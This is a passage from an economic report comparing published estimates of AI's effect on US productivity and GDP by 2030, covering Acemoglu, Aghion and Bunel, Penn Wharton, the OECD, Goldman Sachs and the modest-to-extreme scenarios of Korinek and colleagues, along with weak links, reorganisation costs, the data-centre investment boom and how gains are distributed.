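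He multiplies by the percentage saving, but the working formula uses the logarithm. A 27 percent fall in cost is a fall of 0.31 in logarithms, and using that figure would raise the draft's estimate from 0.71 to 0.83.

Acemoglu argues that even this estimate is probably too high. The experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where actions are clearly linked to results and success is simple to measure. Many of the tasks AI will take on later depend on context and have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, gives the example of diagnosing a persistent cough. Allowing for smaller savings on such tasks lowers the estimated ten-year gain to less than 0.53 percent.

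### Why GDP rises more than TFP

A rise in TFP makes each machine and building more productive, so firms buy more of them, which economists call capital deepening. A 1 percent rise in TFP first raises output by 1 percent. Firms then expand their capital by 1 percent to match, which adds 0.4 percent to output if capital earns 40 percent of income. They then add another 0.4 percent of capital, which raises output by 0.16 percent, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1.67 percent. If capital earns a third of income, the total is 1.5 percent.

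The published estimates are close to this rule. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth, so the labour productivity gain is 1.5 to 1.6 times the TFP gain. Walsh reports that Acemoglu's 0.7 percent TFP gain becomes a GDP gain of about 1.1 percent in a realistic case and 1.8 percent at most.

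In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, extra capital adds more to output than the rule implies, because the capital stock grows more than output does, as expected if AI moves some work from people to machines. Arnon, by contrast, projects the same 1.5 percent gain by 2035 for TFP and for GDP, so he adds nothing for extra capital.

The full multiplier applies only in the long run, because firms need years to plan, finance and build. By 2030 only part of the extra capital will be in place. Forecasters can use the TFP gain unchanged as a cautious estimate of the GDP gain for that year, or multiply it by between 1 and 1.5 for a central estimate.

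### Higher results from much the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula and his labour share of 0.57 but use larger values for the other three inputs: 0.60 for the exposed share, 0.50 for the profitable share, and 0.40 for the cost saving. Multiplying the four inputs gives 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's draft figure. Measured in logarithms, tripling the exposed share accounts for about half of the difference, doubling the profitable share for a third, and the larger cost saving for the rest.

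Aghion and Bunel's 0.60 is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study that rates jobs by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks, and does not weight the result by pay. Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would change little. Two other studies they cite, which rate tasks, find 18.5 and 19.9 percent.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case for raising the profitable share. Acemoglu's 23 percent is for computer vision at the prices of the time, so applying it to the whole decade assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. They cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. At that rate, about half of the vision tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would be about 80 percent.

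Aghion and Bunel describe their 40 percent figure as an average increase in productivity but mistakenly use it as a fall in cost. A worker who produces 40 percent more per hour lowers the labour cost of each unit by only 29 percent, which would reduce their result from 0.68 percentage points a year to 0.49.

The lowest value they consider for each input gives 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu's result, and the highest gives 1.24. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research, but this holds only if one accepts the inputs.

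Aghion and Bunel check their estimate against the effects of earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year, when factories electrified. In the United States it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, as computers and the internet spread. Dividing these increases by 1.5 gives roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points of TFP growth, a range that includes their estimate of 0.68. This agreement is weak support, however, because the method assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as electricity or computers did.

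#### Penn Wharton

Arnon keeps the 23 percent and starts from a labour cost saving of 25 percent, slightly below Acemoglu's. His estimate is higher mainly because he counts 40 percent of work as exposed instead of 20 percent. Both exposure figures come from a second set of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which sorts tasks by how much of each one AI could complete at high quality: none, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all.

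Eloundou and colleagues also gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as the percentage of the task that AI could do. Acemoglu meant to count tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left out the category scored 0.5, although AI could do 50 to 90 percent of those tasks. Arnon includes that category at a weight of 70 percent and raises the weight of the next one from 75 to 95 percent.

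Arnon's reading follows the original definitions. Applying it to Acemoglu's calculation doubles the exposed share and raises his ten-year gain to about 1.3 percent, without assuming any progress in AI since 2023.

Arnon adds an adoption curve, with the 23 percent as its ceiling. The share of GDP affected starts at just under 10 percent and rises to around 15 percent over two decades, as exposed industries grow and more tasks become worth automating. The saving per task rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. He bases the curve on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using ten years after launch. His curve now looks slow, because generative AI reached that level in less than four years, although many of those workers use it rarely.

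#### The OECD

The OECD economists calculate gains for each sector and add them up. They include savings that pass from one industry to another, as when cheaper software lowers a bank's costs, and make a deduction for shifts in spending between sectors. Their 2024 range depends mainly on how fast firms adopt AI and how widely it is useful.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a later brief by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, gives the clearest account of their inputs. They assume a gain of 30 percent per task. They put the share of tasks exposed to AI at 50 to 80 percent in fields such as finance and software, and at 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. They assume that 30 to 60 percent of US firms will use AI by 2034, depending on whether it spreads like electricity, computers or mobile phones. From these inputs, they estimate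 that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth.

Two choices push this range up. The first is that Filippucci and colleagues treat the 30 percent as a gain in TFP, not only as a saving of labour, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk. This removes labour's share from the formula, which alone raises the result by about three quarters. The argument holds for a laptop but not for a warehouse or a power line, so a cautious estimate should keep labour's share.

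These estimates also take the share of firms that use AI as the adoption share, as if every adopting firm used AI for all its exposed tasks. They count only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions, which reduces this problem, but those firms still do many exposed tasks without AI.

The newest estimate from this group is higher again. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project from 65 US industries that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the paper's *Supplemental Appendix*, they average seven studies to get a gain of 37 percent per task. Using 37 percent instead of 30 would raise the top of their 2024 range from 0.6 to about 0.74 points, so the rest of the increase to 0.9 must come from other changes.

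#### Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs published its estimate in March 2023, before Acemoglu's, and used a broader method. According to Cunningham's summary, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani reviewed the work activities of more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 types, up to a middling level of difficulty. They assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where at least half of the work is exposed to AI, and assist those in jobs where 10 to 49 percent is. Under this rule, AI would replace 7 percent of US workers, assist 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. They estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, and that labour productivity would be about 15 percent higher after ten years.

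The 15 percent rise in labour productivity that Goldman Sachs estimates corresponds to a rise of roughly 0.093 in the logarithm of TFP. For the formula to produce that rise, with labour's share at 0.6 and an affected share of 0.25, the adoption share times the gain per task has to be 0.62. This would happen if, for example, everyone used AI for every affected task and the cost of those tasks fell by 46 percent. In Acemoglu's calculation, the same product is 0.07. Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu therefore nearly agree on how much work AI could affect, but disagree about how much of it people will do with AI and how much they will save.

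Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek made similarly generous assumptions in 2023. They estimated an 18 percent gain by multiplying a 30 percent improvement by the 60 percent of the economy that is cognitive work, which assumes 100 percent adoption.

Other economists then used these early figures as inputs. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues, assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher after ten years. Their paper is useful for understanding how a gain spreads through an economy, but it should not count as independent evidence that the gain will be large.

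### The estimates on one scale

The table shows every result converted to a ten-year total. Where a source gives only one of the two productivity measures, the other is calculated using a ratio of 1.5. Converted figures are marked "about".

| Estimate for the US | Affected share | Share of affected work done with AI | Saving or gain per task, percent | TFP after ten years, percent | Labour productivity after ten years, percent | End of the ten years |
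|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.20 | 0.23 | 27, labour only | 0.7 | about 1 | 2034 |
| Arnon | 0.40 | Up to 0.23 | 25, rising to 40, labour only | 1.5 | about 2.2 | 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | Varies by sector | Varies by scenario | 30 | 2.5–6 | 4–9 | 2034 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | 0.10–0.80 by sector | 0.30–0.60 | 30, all inputs | about 3–9 | 4–14 | 2034 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.60 | 0.50 | 40, labour only | 6.8 | about 10 | 2034 |
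| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Varies by sector | Not stated | 37 | Up to 9 | Up to about 14 | 2036 |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.25 | Not stated | Not stated | about 10 | 15 | Ten years after wide adoption |

The International Center for Law & Economics traces forecasters' sharpest disagreements to the share of tasks, adoption and complementary investment. The table supports this for the first two. The gain per task varies much less, from 25 to 40 percent, because most of these authors rely on the same few experiments. If those experiments are misleading, every estimate built on them is wrong in the same direction, and the spread between the estimates does not reflect that error.

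### The objection that Acemoglu holds AI at its 2023 level

Critics object that Acemoglu's estimate is a ten-year forecast based on the AI systems of 2023. If AI improves, it can do more tasks, using it becomes profitable for more of them, and it saves more on each one.

Walsh reports that Acemoglu thinks only two things would change his estimate considerably: a larger fraction of tasks affected within ten years, or AI that makes new discoveries, such as materials and drugs. He considers large scientific advances of this kind unlikely within the decade. He also expects adoption to be slow, partly because firms have to reorganise around AI and partly because large companies do most of the investing while small and medium-sized ones do many of the tasks that AI could help with. He thinks AI will save less on the harder tasks still to come than on the easy ones in the experiments.

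Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate of how many tasks AI would affect was too low. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of work after ten years, but by the spring of 2026 US workers already reported using it for 6.3 percent of their hours. The inputs of Korinek and colleagues imply much less use, but even on their slow adoption path, with an affected share of 0.20, AI reaches 4.8 percent of work by the end of 2030, more than three years before Acemoglu's decade ends.

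His estimate of the saving per task has been much more accurate. The same workers' answers imply that AI cuts the time for the work it assists by 26 percent, almost exactly his 27 percent. Models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, yet the average reported saving is no larger than in the early experiments. One possible reason, which he gave, is that people now also use AI for tasks where it helps less.

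He has not raised his forecast in response to the criticism. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, published after the paper, gives his estimate as a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years and an annual productivity gain of roughly 0.05 percent, which matches his lower figure for hard-to-learn tasks. In it, he is most unsure where new tasks for people working with generative AI will come from and which applications will change how they work.

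Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is still a reasonable cautious figure for AI's total effect on TFP by 2030, close to the 0.7 percent in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but it is out of date as a ceiling for 2034. Combining his saving per task with Arnon's 40 percent for exposure and Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent for profitability gives a gain of 3.1 percent over ten years. That is more than four times Acemoglu's figure, though still in the lower part of the OECD's range and less than a third of what Goldman Sachs expects.

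## Effects the basic calculation leaves out

The basic calculation counts only the costs AI saves on existing tasks. It leaves out the limits set by work AI doesn't speed up, disruption as firms reorganise, faster research, the boom in data-centre construction, and uses of AI that nobody pays for. Most of these would change a cautious estimate only slightly before 2030. Investment is the exception, because a collapse in AI spending could cost the economy more than the entire gain in such an estimate.

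### Weak links

Suppose a house costs $400,000 to build, including $12,000 for drawings and permits. If AI halves the cost of the drawings and permits, the builder saves $6,000, or 1.5 percent of the total. If AI cuts their cost by 99 percent, the builder saves $11,880, or about 3 percent. After that, better AI can save at most another $120, because the rest of the money goes on bricks, bricklayers and other things that AI has not made cheaper.

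In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls steps like bricklaying weak links. Strengthening 17 of a chain's 20 links may do little for the chain if the other three stay weak. His example for the whole economy is software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. He calculates that even an infinite amount of software would make the country only 2 percent richer.

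That result depends on how readily people substitute a cheaper input for others, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, production needs fixed amounts of every input. At 1, people buy enough more of a cheaper input to keep their spending on it constant, as the basic formula assumes. Suppose σ is below 1, an input that accounts for a share s of spending becomes unlimited, and the amounts of all other inputs stay the same. Output then grows by a factor of

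(1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, unlimited software raises output by 2 percent, which matches Jones's figure. The programmers this frees could add about another 2 percent by working elsewhere.

The choice of σ matters far more when AI affects a large part of the economy. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's article includes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, but a rise of 100 percent when σ is 0.5. The evidence does not establish which value is right. Korinek and colleagues trace their 0.5 to a study of three broad occupation groups, and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1.

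Jones's best evidence is the history of computing. A pocket device now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet information technology still accounts for less than 5 percent of national income because prices fell so fast. Income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years. One explanation he considers is that growth would have slowed without inventions like these, and that AI may be the next one to keep it at 2 percent. If so, growth without AI would be lower than most forecasters assume, and adding AI's gain to a 2 percent baseline would overestimate total growth even if the estimate of the gain were correct.

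Weak links delay large gains but do not rule them out. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously they take bottlenecks. It cites a simulation from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, that continues past patterns of automation and finds output about 4 percent higher by 2040. When Jones instead assumes that machines of every kind improve as fast as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent a year within about three decades. Firms can also redesign a product to avoid a weak link, such as by assembling houses from factory-made panels, but few industries could do this on a large scale by 2030.

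Weak links barely change a cautious estimate. With σ at 0.5, they reduce the TFP gain from 0.72 to 0.67 percent using the modest scenario's inputs, and from 15.5 to 13 percent using the fast inputs. Both corrections assume that the gain per task describes finished work, such as software releases. Using the gain in lines of code instead would cause a much larger error.

### Spending shifts towards what AI improves least

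When AI makes something cheaper, people usually buy a little more of it and spend the rest of the saving elsewhere. A company that pays less for legal research might order somewhat more of it and also refit its offices. Spending therefore moves towards work that AI has not made cheaper, such as building, cooking and nursing, so each further improvement in AI applies to a smaller part of the economy.

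This effect is again small in the modest scenario, which uses cautious inputs. With σ at 0.5, work done with AI falls from 2.4 percent of spending to 2.1 percent. With the fast inputs, it falls from 18 percent to 13 percent.

This is the same loss as the one from weak links, measured through spending, so a forecaster should subtract it only once. Estimates that add up gains industry by industry need the correction if they hold each industry's weight at today's level. The OECD economists already deduct it.

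As people get richer, they also tend to spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care. But in a cautious scenario, AI raises incomes in 2030 by only about 1 percent, which is too little to change spending patterns much.

### Reorganisation and the J-curve

Firms pay to reorganise around AI before they benefit from it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this distorts official figures. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which is part of GDP. When its staff spend a month redesigning how it handles orders, the firm also gains something lasting, but the statistics mostly show only that it produced less that month.

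Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. For one year, five of them stop producing goods to reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million for the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. The next year, all 100 work with the new methods and produce $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 14 percent, although the new methods are only 8 percent better than the old ones. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

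Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are reorganising and overstate it afterwards. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected US statistics for the unrecorded investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. By the end of 2017, their corrected level of total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official one, a gap that had built up over decades.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, similarly points out that productivity gains from technologies like AI have historically come years after the investment. The lack of a large gain by 2026 therefore does not rule out a later one, but it isn't evidence for one either, since productivity would look the same if AI did little.

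Even a small amount of reorganisation could noticeably lower recorded output in 2030. Suppose the average worker spends 12 minutes of a 40-hour week learning to use AI or rearranging work around it. Then 0.5 percent of labour adds nothing to recorded output. Because labour earns 60 percent of income, recorded output is about 0.3 percent lower, which offsets nearly half of the modest scenario's TFP gain. The 12 minutes are illustrative, but they are not an extreme assumption while firms are changing how they work.

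Firms lose some output while they reorganise to use AI. A forecast of reported GDP for 2030 should include this loss, but an estimate of AI's lasting effect should exclude it because output recovers when the reorganisation ends. The dip in output is deeper when adoption is fast, since more firms reorganise at once.

### Faster research

AI could also raise growth by speeding up the discovery of new ideas. Korinek and colleagues include this effect and find that it adds very little by 2030:

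| Scenario | Stock of ideas in 2030, percent above the no-AI path | Addition to TFP, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Substantial | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Extreme | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The effect is small because the model assumes that AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so research spending rises only as much as GDP does. If AI raises GDP by 5 percent, research spending also rises by 5 percent, and TFP growth from new ideas goes from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. A few years of this extra growth add almost nothing to the level of output. New ideas also get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up about a third higher. If it stayed there permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but most of that increase would take decades.

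Korinek and colleagues call these effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, research makes people better at everything they do but doesn't improve AI. They include progress in AI, even any that AI itself causes, in their assumption about how the gain per task changes over time.

In other models, AI does research directly, its discoveries improve AI, and the better AI does more research. Growth speeds up if this happens faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the values that Korinek and colleagues use, research input has to rise by 2.86 percent for every 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas to keep ideas growing at the same rate. In their model it rises by only about 1 percent, because the additional ideas make the economy richer by roughly that much. If each 1 percent increase in ideas improved AI researchers enough to raise research input by more than 2.86 percent, the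 growth of ideas would accelerate.

Some economists have worked on both sides of this question. Anton Korinek co-wrote a 2026 model in which AI research sets off explosive growth, and Jones co-wrote a 2019 paper in which growth can become infinite. The results differ because of different assumptions about how much of research AI can do and whether the findings improve AI. The Korinek model assumes that physical work, such as laboratory experiments, still holds research back.

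A cautious estimate for 2030 can leave out the effect of AI on research in general. Even if AI found a promising drug in 2027, the drug would probably still be in clinical trials in 2030. Faster research on AI itself could matter much sooner, but it belongs in the assumption about capability. A forecaster who extends the recent trend in time horizons has already included some of this effect, and adding a separate adjustment for it would count that part twice.

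### What AI investment adds to GDP now

Building a data centre adds to GDP as soon as work on it starts, whether or not AI ever makes anyone more productive. But the United States imports much of the equipment. When a US company installs a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP.

AI's net contribution to GDP growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by Soto and colleagues, in percentage points of annualised growth. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 points and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, imports subtracted 0.45 points and the net contribution was 0.73, about a third of that quarter's 2.1 percent growth.

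US GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 percent, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled each other out. Some of those imports came early, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) links the surge to a tariff on some chip materials due to start on 4 December.

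Other estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information-processing equipment and software. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". Much of the gap exists because Furman's figure does not subtract imports.

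In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) subtracts imports and still attributes about a third of growth in 2026 to AI. He counts nearly all growth in computer and software investment as AI, which he suspects makes the result somewhat too high. Shares of growth are also misleading when growth is slow. A contribution of 0.5 percentage points is a quarter of 2 percent growth but half of 1 percent growth, so points are the better measure. Based on the Federal Reserve economists' figures, a reasonable estimate of AI's contribution is a few tenths of a point a year.

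Rising share prices add to this through consumer spending. Knightley estimates that US households' financial assets have gained $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release, and that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar gained. He spreads that spending over three and a half years, which makes it worth 0.44 percent of GDP. Economists usually define a figure like the 1.5 cents as spending per year, which would make the effect more than three times as large. But AI did not cause all of the rise in wealth.

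AI investment also draws resources away from other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Without the AI boom, some of the workers building data centres would have built something else, so the accounting overstates the boom's contribution.

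None of this should go on top of an estimate that already includes capital deepening, because data centres are part of that extra capital.

### How slow progress could reverse the boom

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Apollo Global Management expected the largest cloud companies to invest about $646 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP, according to Fortune (2026). This spending would add almost nothing to growth after 2026 if the companies kept it at 2 percent of GDP until 2030, and it would reduce growth if they cut it.

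Slow progress in AI could cause such a cut. Companies are borrowing against the revenue they expect from better systems and more customers. If the systems don't improve, lenders and shareholders will expect less revenue. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

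Hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as long leases on data centres, at more than $4 trillion. It said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

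Suppose hyperscalers halve their investment within a year, a cut worth 1 percent of GDP. Imports would fall too. In the two quarters that Axios reports, imports offset between 38 and 81 percent of AI spending, so the direct loss to US output would be 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Growth would also lose the few tenths of a point that rising investment now adds. Household wealth would probably stop growing, which would take about two thirds of a point off growth, according to Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*. As a rough estimate, these effects together would lower growth from a little over 2 percent to between 0.5 and 1 percent.

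Output would fall outright only if something else also went wrong. If households lost $11 trillion, a third of what they have gained since late 2022, they would cut their spending by another 0.5 percent of GDP at Knightley's 1.5 cents per dollar, bringing growth close to zero. Losses at lenders could then push growth below zero. Share prices can fall quickly. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, though prices partly recovered.

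Even a recession would not necessarily push output below the no-AI path, because that path excludes the boom. Output would fall below it only if workers and money were slow to move from AI back to other uses, or if bad debts kept sound firms from borrowing. Both often happen after investment booms, but economies usually recover within a few years, so a collapse in 2027 would reduce output in 2030 less than one in 2029.

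Korinek and colleagues' scenarios leave out business cycles and financial disruption. Their modest scenario combines slow progress with a larger capital stock, so it assumes investors keep investing despite modest results. A more cautious forecaster could use that scenario's TFP gain instead of its GDP gain, and model a reversal in investment as a separate scenario with a stated date.

### New products and unpaid uses

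GDP counts most products at the price people pay for them, so if a student learns algebra from a free chatbot, the lessons add nothing to GDP. If the student also stops paying a tutor $50 an hour, GDP falls, although the student may be learning just as much.

Households pay very little for AI. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Across all of the country's households, about 130 million, that comes to roughly $1 billion a year, or 0.003 percent of GDP.

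The benefit to users is probably much larger. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. For 82 million users, this came to about $97 billion in 2024, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Answers to such questions are uncertain, and some of the benefit came from using AI at work, which GDP may already include. But many more people use AI now than in 2024, so the total has probably grown.

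Paid services have a related problem. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft the same number of contracts and charges half as much. Unless the price index captures the lower fee, the firm's recorded output halves even though its clients receive the same service.

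Better health could eventually be worth more than all of these effects. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's may matter more for people's welfare than its effect on growth. GDP captures little of the value of an extra year of healthy life. Little of this benefit is likely to arrive by 2030, for the same reasons that apply to research in general.

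GDP can also overstate AI's benefits because it counts some harms as output, such as the manipulation and attacks Acemoglu describes. A report should therefore list these harms, along with unpaid benefits, separately from its GDP estimate.

### Which omissions make an estimate too low or too high

Accounting for faster research, continued growth in AI investment and unpaid uses would raise the basic estimate, while accounting for weak links, shifts in spending, the work of reorganising firms and a possible fall in investment would lower it. The sizes given below for these effects assume cautious inputs.

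| Effect left out | Estimate without it | Approximate size by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Too low | 0.04 percent of TFP |
| Continued growth in AI investment | Too low, unless it includes capital deepening | A few tenths of a percent of GDP for each year it lasts |
| Unpaid uses | Too low for people's welfare, correct for GDP | At least 0.3 percent of GDP, if use stays above its 2024 level |
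| Weak links and shifts in spending | Too high | 0.05 percent of TFP |
| Reorganisation | Too high for recorded output | 0.3 percent of GDP, if it takes 12 minutes a week |
| Reversal of AI investment | Too high | 1 to 2 percent of GDP in the worst year |

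## Conservative and optimistic scenarios compared

Korinek and colleagues ran three sets of inputs, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change, through a single model of the US economy. Their scenarios are easier to compare than estimates by different economists, because every difference between the results comes from the inputs.

### Three futures in one model

In the model, AI affects tasks only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It affects other workers, such as electricians and cooks, only through changes in pay and in demand for their work. Each scenario combines the three inputs of the working formula with assumptions about how much AI harms workers.

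| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption share | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Work done with AI, percent of all work | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside a worker's own group (1 = same as inside it) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

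The modest values in the last three rows resemble recent experience. In about half of conversations on Claude's website, people hand the task to the AI rather than work on it together. From 1987 to 2017, new tasks made up for about half of those lost to automation. The 0.17 reflects how often unemployed Americans moved between the two groups in the 2010s. The extreme values for job search are closer to guesswork, since AI has not yet displaced many workers.

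The extreme scenario therefore assumes harsher conditions for displaced workers as well as faster progress and adoption, all of which raise its unemployment rate. It also assumes that growing employers advertise new jobs faster than in the modest scenario, which lowers unemployment.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
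| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Labour's share of income, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
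| Unemployment among cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment among all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary GDP growth, spread over four years. In the substantial scenario, growth in the year before 2030 exceeds the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the extreme scenario has no precedent in US history.

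Korinek and colleagues present the modest scenario as close to the estimates by Acemoglu and the OECD, and the substantial one as close to the forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. But the modest scenario reaches a slightly larger gain by 2030 than Acemoglu estimates over ten years. Korinek and colleagues also group Arnon's Penn Wharton estimate with the substantial scenario, although that estimate, 1.5 percent by 2035, is much nearer the modest one.

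The public's expectations are closest to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of each of 3,259 survey respondents, and the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half. Readers can try their own inputs in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model.

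### Who gets the gain

TFP rises by the same amount whether AI automates a task or helps a person do it, as long as the cost falls equally, but the effects on wages and GDP differ. A worker assisted by AI still earns the pay for the task, whereas automation shifts that pay to whoever owns the computers, even if the saving is tiny, and firms need more capital.

This explains why GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in the modest scenario. If all AI use in that scenario were assistance, the paper's approximate equations imply that GDP would rise by about 1.1 percent instead of 1.6, and the average wage by about 1.0 percent instead of 0.7. Nearly a third of the modest GDP gain therefore depends on half of AI use being automation and on investors supplying the capital for it. For a forecaster who doubts either assumption, 1.1 percent is the better estimate of GDP growth in this scenario.

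Pay rises in other occupations, such as builders and nurses' aides, because demand for their work grows with output and displaced office workers are slow to retrain. In the extreme scenario, pay in these occupations rises 34 percent, while cognitive workers' pay falls 11.5 percent. Total labour income is only 0.5 percent above the no-AI path, while capital income is 81 percent above it. To keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to them, about as much as it spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

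In the extreme scenario, the figures for jobs and wages are much less certain than the direction of output. They depend on how fast pay in cognitive occupations falls when demand for the work falls, and Korinek and colleagues assume that pay makes half of the adjustment in a year. If pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42 percent below the no-AI path, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If half of the adjustment took seven years, their pay would be 2.8 percent above the no-AI path, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

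The results depend as much on the supply of capital. The main results assume that a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply rose by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain would shrink from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent below the no-AI path. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, GDP would be 43 percent above that path and the average wage 30 percent above it.

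Workers could also lose a lot of income without extreme progress. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's progress and adoption with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job search. GDP was 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. A finance ministry and an unemployment fund could therefore need very different plans even if they agree on how much AI will raise output.

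### The authors' caveats and their employer

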